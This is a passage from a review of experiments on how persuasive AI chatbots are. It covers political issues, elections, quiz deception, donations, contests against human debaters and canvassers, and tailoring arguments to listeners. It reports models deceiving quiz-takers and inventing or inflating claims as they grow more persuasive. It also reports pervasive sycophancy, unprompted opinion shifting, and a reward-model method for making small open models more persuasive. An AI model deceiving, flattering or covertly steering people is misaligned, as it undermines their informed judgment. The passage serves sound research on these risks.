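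The models had instructions to persuade participants of a given position, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their payment, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges, or nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a chat than in its own message.

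A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a real change of opinion, but far less durable than the change in the conspiracy experiments. Perhaps people keep hearing opposing arguments about tax or immigration, but rarely hear anyone argue again that the moon landing was faked. The results would also fit another explanation, that answering a person's own reasons has a longer-lasting effect than making a general case.

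The researchers varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about the listener:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| The same, in commercial models | 0.63 |
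| Training open models on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving it information about the listener | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, most clearly when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training in conversation. They found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each developer trains in its own way. For example, the March 2025 GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

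**Post-training.** Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, including training to hold a conversation. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them presumably comes from changes OpenAI made in post-training. That gap is larger than the gain of about 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

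Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Somebody could therefore build a persuasive model without using a large company's system or getting around its safeguards. The method helped commercial models less, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

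Personalisation added less than a point to the models' persuasive effect in every version tested. Some models received the listener's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained or steered with that information and nine further details, such as age, party and level of education. The effect is smaller than people worried about political microtargeting would expect, but it measures only the value of having the information in advance. A model without that information can still respond to what the listener says during the conversation. Experiments that fit the argument to someone's values or personality address a narrower question.

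The researchers compared instructing the model to use each of seven strategies with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length.

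Because the facts strategy succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The reward model increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect, but less in commercial models than in open ones. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness that those conditions could explain.

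This is good evidence that arguments dense with claims persuade people, but it doesn't quite prove that the claims themselves are the cause. The strategy a model used was randomly assigned, but the number of claims it made was not. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more serious or confident. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.76, but the data were compatible with values from 0.05 to 0.99.

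### More claims, fewer of them true

Most of the models' claims were accurate. GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of them as more true than false, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

Instructing the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The same instructions lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while training them on successful conversations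 made them more accurate but not more persuasive.

To see how persuasive the models could be, the researchers selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on what they had learned about models, training and instructions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Conversations overall averaged about 6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

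Falsehoods could be the cause of the extra persuasion or just a by-product of it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also had no advantage over accurate ones once the researchers took account of the total number. A plausible reading is that a model asked for ever more evidence runs out of solid material and fills the gap with whatever sounds right. (The test was a mild one, though, since the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.)

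The third conspiracy experiment seems to contradict this, because GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting theories when it had to be truthful. It made about as many substantial claims per conversation as before, roughly 12, so a shortage of claims can't explain the drop. The topics may explain the difference. Most political issues have real evidence on both sides, so inventing more adds little to a persuader's case. Real evidence for a faked moon landing is scarce, so false claims would help a model's argument much more.

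It is unclear whether participants responded to better reasons or to more claims than they could check. Some results favour reasons, since the 2024 conversations changed minds with claims that were almost all true, and very large shifts were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. But participants couldn't have done much checking. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, the models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, and the typical conversation lasted 9.6 minutes. That is roughly 270 words a minute, which is a normal reading pace and leaves no time to look anything up. It is hard to see how participants could tell strong evidence from a good imitation of it under those conditions, so whether they end up better informed depends mostly on whether the model's claims are true.

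### Voters in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, December 2025) applied the design to elections. Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. They randomly assigned the chatbot to support one of the leading candidates.

In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These shifts are small compared with those in the other experiments, but Lin and colleagues estimate that the larger one is about four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. The American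 shifts were probably smaller partly because most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and had firm opinions of him.

Facts mattered here too, as the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Their claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had given both sides equivalent instructions.

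### Speech and flattery

Nearly all of these experiments used text. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) instead had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants rated their opinion on an 11-point scale before and after. The researchers instructed the model to hold one of the two positions or no position, but did not tell it to persuade. A control group recorded their views with no model present.

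Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards that position, and people who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". So GPT-4o shifted opinion on this topic without any instruction to take a side, and it shifted it towards the position for which it was more persuasive when assigned a side.

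In the transcripts, the "not far enough" version brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. The "too far" version used evidence in 88%, hedged and changed the subject more often, and addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of those who disagreed. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o argues more coherently for positions close to those it picked up in training. They acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for the other side, and that participants may have felt some social pressure to support feminism. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, so it can't separate these explanations.

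The researchers also measured sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Their definition includes softening disagreement until it no longer challenges the user, and by that definition sycophancy appeared in 87% to 98% of conversations. People who encountered it felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

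Frantzi and colleagues conclude that flattery affects how a conversation feels, while the arguments change opinions. The claim about arguments fits the experiments on facts. The claim about flattery is harder to establish here, because few conversations lacked sycophancy, which left little to compare with. The estimated effect of sycophancy was close to zero, but the margin of error was about half a point in either direction, larger than the entire effect of talking to the version with no position. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

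### During the conversation, and week after week

Rating a belief repeatedly during a conversation can show when somebody changes their mind, which one rating before and one after can't. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. About half of them (44 of 84) hardly changed their rating. The other 40 shifted a long way early on, then moved part of the way back before the end, so an average across everyone would describe neither group. The early shift also suggests that a longer conversation wouldn't necessarily have a larger effect. However, the sample is small, and having to keep rating a belief may make people pay more attention to it.

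In the same project, GPT-5 shifted people's views on decisions in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Control participants, who rated a statement but chatted about something unrelated, shifted significantly less. Changing your mind about whether to resign could have consequences for you, while a shift of several points on a national policy may have none.

The effects of repeated chatbot conversations could add up, fade or provoke resistance. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data for studying this. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a model about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and the same model, which was one of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large.

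After each conversation, participants reported how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. They also divided an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a relevant charity. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so researchers can use the data to compare the models. However, they can't calculate the effect of talking to a model compared with not talking to one, because there was no control group. Self-reported change is also a weaker measure than asking for people's opinions before and after the conversation, because it relies on them remembering what they used to think.

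The conversations weren't much like ordinary use, either. Participants had to write at least 50 words to begin, and the website gave them cards with suggestions for challenging the model. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in a participant's first message and never let the participant change the subject.

The largest difference between these experiments and everyday life may be how much attention people pay. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, fact-filled conversations persuade best, but that it is unclear how many people would sit through one about politics outside a survey. An experiment can show that a conversation caused an average shift among people who agreed to have it, but finding out how often such conversations happen requires data on everyday use. Talk2AI gives some idea of how quickly interest can fall, since 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed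 all four conversations.

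## Contests between models and human persuaders

Most experiments on belief change compare people who talked to a model with people who didn't. They can show that a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points, but not whether a person could have moved it as far in the same time. If people persuade equally well, models mainly make persuasion cheaper, but if models do better, anyone with access to one can get more influence than a hired persuader could offer.

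Whether a model is more persuasive than people depends on which people it is compared with. It is easy to outdo a paid survey participant who types only one line. Outperforming a professional is stronger evidence of the model's skill, but only if the contest lets professionals use their own skills. Someone who usually works face to face, or in a team with weeks to prepare, may lose most of their advantage in a chat window.

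### Political consultants

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, recruited eight people from American political consulting firms. The consultants wrote 18 messages for or against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages on the same claims at around 187 words, the consultants' average length. The 4,955 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, read messages by either the consultants or GPT-4, or read no messages before answering the questions.

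GPT-4 was 3.0 points more persuasive than the consultants when arguing for the claims and 2.4 points more persuasive when arguing against them. The reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about two points. Telling GPT-4 to write like a member of the reader's party did not make it significantly more persuasive overall.

GPT-4's lead over the consultants came entirely from positions associated with the American right. The model, which dates from 2023, beat them by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 points when arguing for deportation and 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the three opposing positions, the differences were 1.5 points or less and none was significant. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their others, so they don't seem to have put less effort into them, but people may argue less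 well for things they don't believe.

Each position had only three human messages, so one weak message could have noticeably affected the results. Consultants also rarely write essays of 8 to 12 sentences unaided.

### Amateurs with money at stake

In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the human persuaders were amateurs who earned bonuses when quiz takers chose the answers they argued for. The quiz takers were paid for accuracy. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A later version, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), adds a second model and an analysis of the chats.

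The table shows how often quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of differences that fit the data reasonably well.

| The persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human | Claude's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

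People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Truthful arguments raised accuracy to 82.4% when they came from Claude and to 78.0% when they came from human persuaders. Deceptive arguments lowered it to 55.1% and 62.4% respectively, so Claude reduced accuracy by about twice as much as the humans did. Claude's lead may have been larger when it deceived partly because people would often have answered correctly anyway, which left truthful persuaders less room to change their answers.

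Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders stayed at the same level. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had resisted Claude's argument for a wrong answer and stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people can learn to distrust a model they catch misleading them.

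DeepSeek v3, the second model, did less well. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for humans on the same types of question, but the difference was not significant. It was significantly better than humans only at deceiving people, by 6.5 percentage points. The human figures came from the first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

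The bonuses gave the human persuaders an incentive but couldn't make them more skilled. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with 70 for Claude.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for people who might be more persuasive than a model. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 typed conversations with a model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a model that discussed a neutral topic. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The results here come from the revised version of November 2026.

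The human side included:

- 132 laypeople with no special selection;
- 87 laypeople who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament;
- 56 debaters from world championship competition;
- canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, 19 of whom took part in the contest over political opinions. Half of these had held around 10,000 conversations or more in their careers.

The first three experiments covered ten positions on British policy. Experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise, and they competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

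Across the first two experiments, the models moved people 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the models did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points (5.4 to 8.5), and the models moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. The overall gap between models and humans was 16.5 points (12.9 to 20.1).

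Champion debaters and people who had held thousands of doorstep conversations thus trailed the models by about the same amount. Persuaders within each group also differed very little, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points, and no individual did better than the models. That estimate is uncertain because each debater had only about 18 conversations, which makes it hard to distinguish skill from luck.

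Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool. They could practise against the model that had beaten them, go over their past results and see what the model would have written at important moments. The 43 coached debaters still fell 4.1 points short of the model. Coaching may explain why the gap was smaller than in the earlier experiment, but other differences between the two experiments could also have contributed.

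### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured donations to the charity Save the Children. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did (2.6 to 9.5), and Claude's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average than the canvassers' donors (10.0 to 15.8).

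Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than Claude's lead in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar format, since canvassing normally happens in person. The stakes were low too, because participants were deciding about a pound they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's past donors had given an average of about £36.50.

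A follow-up survey in September 2026 makes the victory look smaller. The researchers asked participants in the first three experiments about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 replied:

| Effect on attitudes, in points | Just after | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

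The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The models retained 14% of their initial effect and the humans 5%, which could not be distinguished from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Does the model win by writing more?

A model can write a long, detailed reply almost at once, while a person has to think and type. The rules of the contest increased this advantage. The researchers turned off copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. They had to write every message from scratch, although a real campaign worker could paste in prepared answers.

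The second experiment tested the explanation by slowing some of the models down. Delaying the replies was simple, but models don't reliably keep to a word limit. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore adjusted the requested length every day:

Next day's target = (debaters' average length − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice, the models' final averages were slightly higher than the debaters'.

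| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Shortfall against the unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |
| Slowed models | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The slowed models did no better than the coached debaters. This is the best evidence for the explanation because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slowed models. But they changed speed and length together, so it is unclear how much each one mattered. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply is also tedious, and participants' enjoyment fell by 6.4 points on a 100-point scale.

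Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell further, by about 11.8 points each, which fits the idea that the restriction mainly removed information. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of models and humans, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Humans and models did not differ significantly after adjustment for the number of claims.

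The count included false claims, and people were poor at spotting them. It remains unclear why making more claims helps. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. As in the earlier experiments on political issues, the link between the number of claims and persuasion is only a correlation.

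The human experts' choice of approach may not explain why they were less persuasive than the models. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, and the models were 6.0 points more persuasive than this group (4.4 to 7.6). But the humans who said they relied mainly on facts were no more persuasive, perhaps because facts don't help much if you can type only a few of them.

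Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that models win by sounding certain. In the quiz, Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used them more often were more successful. These words contributed an estimated 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7) to Claude's lead. The estimate for the amount of text was larger but imprecise, at 4.8 points (−1.4 to 10.9), so the quiz neither establishes nor rules out volume as an explanation. In the contests with experts, the models used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so sounding certain can't explain the models' wins in general.

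DeepSeek wrote 51 words per question to the humans' 14 yet had no significant overall lead, which counts against the simplest version of the volume account. Extra evidence may not help much on a trivia question with two possible answers, whereas someone deciding about a tax or a benefit can consider many separate points. The donation experiment didn't include a slowed model, so it is also unknown whether volume explains Claude's success at raising money.

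### Why earlier studies found a draw

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined direct comparisons between models and humans published up to May 2025. Only seven studies met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The average difference was 0.02 in the models' favor (−0.05 to 0.09), measured in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the models were ahead by 0.4 points, with an interval from about 1 point behind to about 2 points ahead.

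That average combines very different results. Around three-quarters of the variation between the estimates was beyond what chance would produce, so the models probably won some contests and lost others. The seven studies include the quiz with Claude and an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated people, sometimes after being given personal information about them.

Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, most of them under 200 words, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A model can gain little from its speed in a short written message, because people can take their time writing one and the reader sees about the same amount of text either way. The consultants worked under similar conditions and also came close to a draw on the positions they agreed with.

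When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the topic and the format together, the models did better against human persuaders in live conversation than in single messages, by 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77). This agrees with the volume explanation but is weak support for it, because they estimated five such differences from 12 data points. The same analysis also estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

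Models pulled ahead in the 2026 contests even though their human opponents were better prepared and offered larger rewards than most people in the earlier studies. Newer models are probably part of the reason. But when slowed down, these models only drew with coached debaters, so much of their lead seems to depend on formats that let them use their speed. There is therefore no contradiction in models matching people in short messages and beating them in long typed conversations.

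### Speech and face-to-face persuasion

If the models' advantage comes from producing more words, speech should narrow the gap. At about 150 words a minute, a typical speaking rate, one of the unrestricted models' 294-word messages would take about two minutes to say. A debater who took 95 seconds to type 54 words could speak more than 200 in that time. The result with the slowed models suggests a spoken contest might be close to a draw. But a speaking model could still answer without a pause and recall more facts than most people, so it might keep part of its lead.

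No experiment described here has compared a model with a human persuader in spoken conversation. In a small test by Moore and colleagues, 24 people talked with a model whose spoken replies lasted at most 30 seconds, and it persuaded them more than a control conversation did. This suggests that a model can persuade through short spoken replies, although the participants could also read a transcript on the screen.

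A person in the same room may have other advantages, such as rapport or standing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this but give two reasons for caution. Earlier research found that political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. Another experiment found that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. Neither study tested persuasion in settings such as a courtroom or a doorstep.

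The persuaders in all these contests were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or a family doctor, whom the person already trusts, may need far fewer than 37 claims.

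## Tailoring arguments to the listener's values

Tailoring means fitting an argument to what is known of the listener, such as their values, personality or stated reasons. Friends and family doctors can do this because they know the person they are talking to, but a language model can do it for thousands of strangers at very little cost. One well-studied form is moral reframing, which means supporting a position with values the listener already holds, even if different values led the speaker to it.

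### One policy in two moral vocabularies

Research on moral reframing draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives put more weight on the other three. Suppose that the neighbour who wants the cycle lane drafts two notes to the neighbour who doesn't:

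- **Fairness.** "Drivers have almost the whole road. Children, and families who can't afford a car, have just as much right to cross town safely."
- **Loyalty.** "This street has always looked after its own. Our children should be able to cycle to the school we all went to."

Both notes support the same lane, and a reader who cares more about community than equality may prefer the second. But if he opposes the lane because he would lose his parking space, neither note addresses that objection.

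People rarely appeal to the other side's values when they argue. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked 93 liberals to write arguments persuading conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for succeeding (Stanford News, 2015). Liberal values appeared in 74% of the arguments and conservative values in 9%, while 34% contradicted conservative values. Conservatives did much the same when they tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language. Yet when the researchers showed other people two arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives recognised that the one reframed to fit the other side's values would be more persuasive to that side. Most people can therefore recognise a reframed argument, though few think to write one, and a language model can write one on request.

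Feinberg and Willer then tested reframed articles on the people who would usually oppose each position:

| Position | Audience | Reframed argument | Compared with | Extra support, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Conservatives | Uninsured people mean more disease (purity) | Health care is a right (fairness) | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | The military helps poor people get ahead (fairness) | The military unites the nation (loyalty, authority) | 0.52 |
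| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Everyone deserves equal treatment (fairness) | 0.58 |
| English as official language | Liberals | Immigrants would face less discrimination (fairness) | A history of neckties | 0.42 |

In the marriage experiment, a control group read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty article were 0.52 points more supportive than conservatives in the control group, which suggests that the reframed article increased support and didn't just annoy people less than the usual one. However, the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. The samples also leaned left, and the figures for conservatives are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the health and marriage experiments, that person scored just under 5 on a scale where 4 is moderate and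 7 is very conservative, so the results are weak evidence about committed conservatives.

Later work has used larger samples. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) found in two experiments with 4,138 participants that a presidential candidate gained support by presenting a redistributive programme in terms of values such as patriotism. It is less certain why reframing works. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of teaching notes on Feinberg and Willer's earlier research on climate change, points out that the success of reframing is hard to explain if the evidence for cultural differences in moral psychology is weak.

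### Isolating the effect of tailoring

A persuader can tailor arguments to more than values. An advertisement aimed at personality might stress novelty to someone who scores high on openness to experience. Demographic facts such as age, education and party are easier to obtain, but a model must still infer from them what a 60-year-old Republican thinks about cycle lanes. A person's own stated reasons require the least guesswork. If the neighbour says he needs the parking space, the model can respond to that concern, much as a model did in Costello and colleagues' conversations with conspiracy believers.

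Showing that a tailored message persuades better than no message doesn't show that tailoring helps, because a generic message might have worked just as well. Researchers need to have the same model write messages with and without the listener's data, and to give another group messages tailored to someone else. If the mismatched messages work as well as the matched ones, fit with the listener can't explain the effect, and the instruction to tailor may simply have produced livelier writing.

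In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made all these comparisons with 8,587 Americans. A control group read nothing. GPT-4 wrote everyone else a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. For the tailored messages, it had one to nine facts about the reader, from a list of seven demographic and three political attributes. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support, compared with the control group.

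| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong attributes | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than no message, but on average they did no better than generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The reported significance level implies that tailoring's average effect, compared with generic messages, was between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.8. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was not significant.

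Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may not depend on who is reading. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring, because the instructions for tailored messages also told GPT-4 to act as a microtargeting expert and to hide what it knew. It also covers only one model and one way of instructing it, so the result doesn't show that tailoring by AI can't work, as Hackenburg and Margetts emphasise in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024).

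Misjudging a listener may reduce persuasion more than judging them correctly improves it. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes were about half as persuasive as generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern in donation appeals. Falsely personalised appeals consistently underperformed, while correctly personalised ones raised more than generic ones in its second study but not its first.

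In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested customised and interactive messages on controversial American issues. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. They ran two experiments with nearly 3,700 adults, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

### Studies that found gains

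Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages on consumer and political topics to match people's psychological profiles. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. If matching did nothing, about half would have gone in the expected direction and only one or two would have been significant. This is good evidence that matching can have an effect, but the count doesn't show how large the effect is or how much more persuasive a matched message is than a strong generic one.

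Personality matching also appeared to work in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, where 440 people in one study and 804 in another rated ten real political advertisements from Facebook. The researchers scored each advertisement by how much it should appeal to people high in openness, then calculated the mismatch with each reader:

Mismatch = |reader's openness − advertisement's openness|

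The reader and the advertisement are each scored in standard deviations from the average. A reader at +1 and an advertisement at −1 have a mismatch of 2, and a perfect fit scores 0. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it fitted them better, but an advertisement can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

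In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 900 American participants to rate their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, before and after a live debate. One proposition was that students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against the proposition, with either GPT-4 or another participant as the opponent. Participants had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

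The researchers converted the ratings so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. For people who had argued for the proposition, the score was 6 minus the rating, so someone who argued for uniforms and gave a final rating of 2 scored 4. The researchers then compared people's odds of scoring above each level from 1 to 4, adjusting for their initial agreement.

The odds of a higher score were 81.2% higher (26.0% to 160.7%) for people who debated GPT-4 with data than for people who debated a human without data. They were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without data and 15.7% lower for humans with data, but neither difference was significant. If 40 of 100 people scored above 3 after debating a human without data, the odds would be 40 to 60. Raising those odds by 81.2% would bring the number to about 55, and raising them by 21.9%, as with GPT-4 without data, would bring it to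 about 45.

The 81.2% figure compares a model with data to a human without it, so it combines the effects of the model and the data. The difference between GPT-4 with and without data, which isolates the effect of the data, was 48.7%, with a range from −2.9% to 127.6%. The original paper reported this difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed that to a calculation error and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. The estimate still suggests a benefit, and with only 150 debates in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. It also had no condition in which GPT-4 received the wrong person's data.

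The larger number has already misled other researchers. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) credits personalisation with the whole 81.2%, as if the baseline had been the same persuader without personal data. It then personalised the messages in every condition except the neutral control, so its experiment can't show whether personalisation helped.

### Values against information

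In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested whether appealing to a person's values makes a model more persuasive when it has already been given the person's reasons for a belief. Before the 2024 US election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. As in the earlier conspiracy experiments, participants gave their reasons and rated a summary of their claim. They also rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result.

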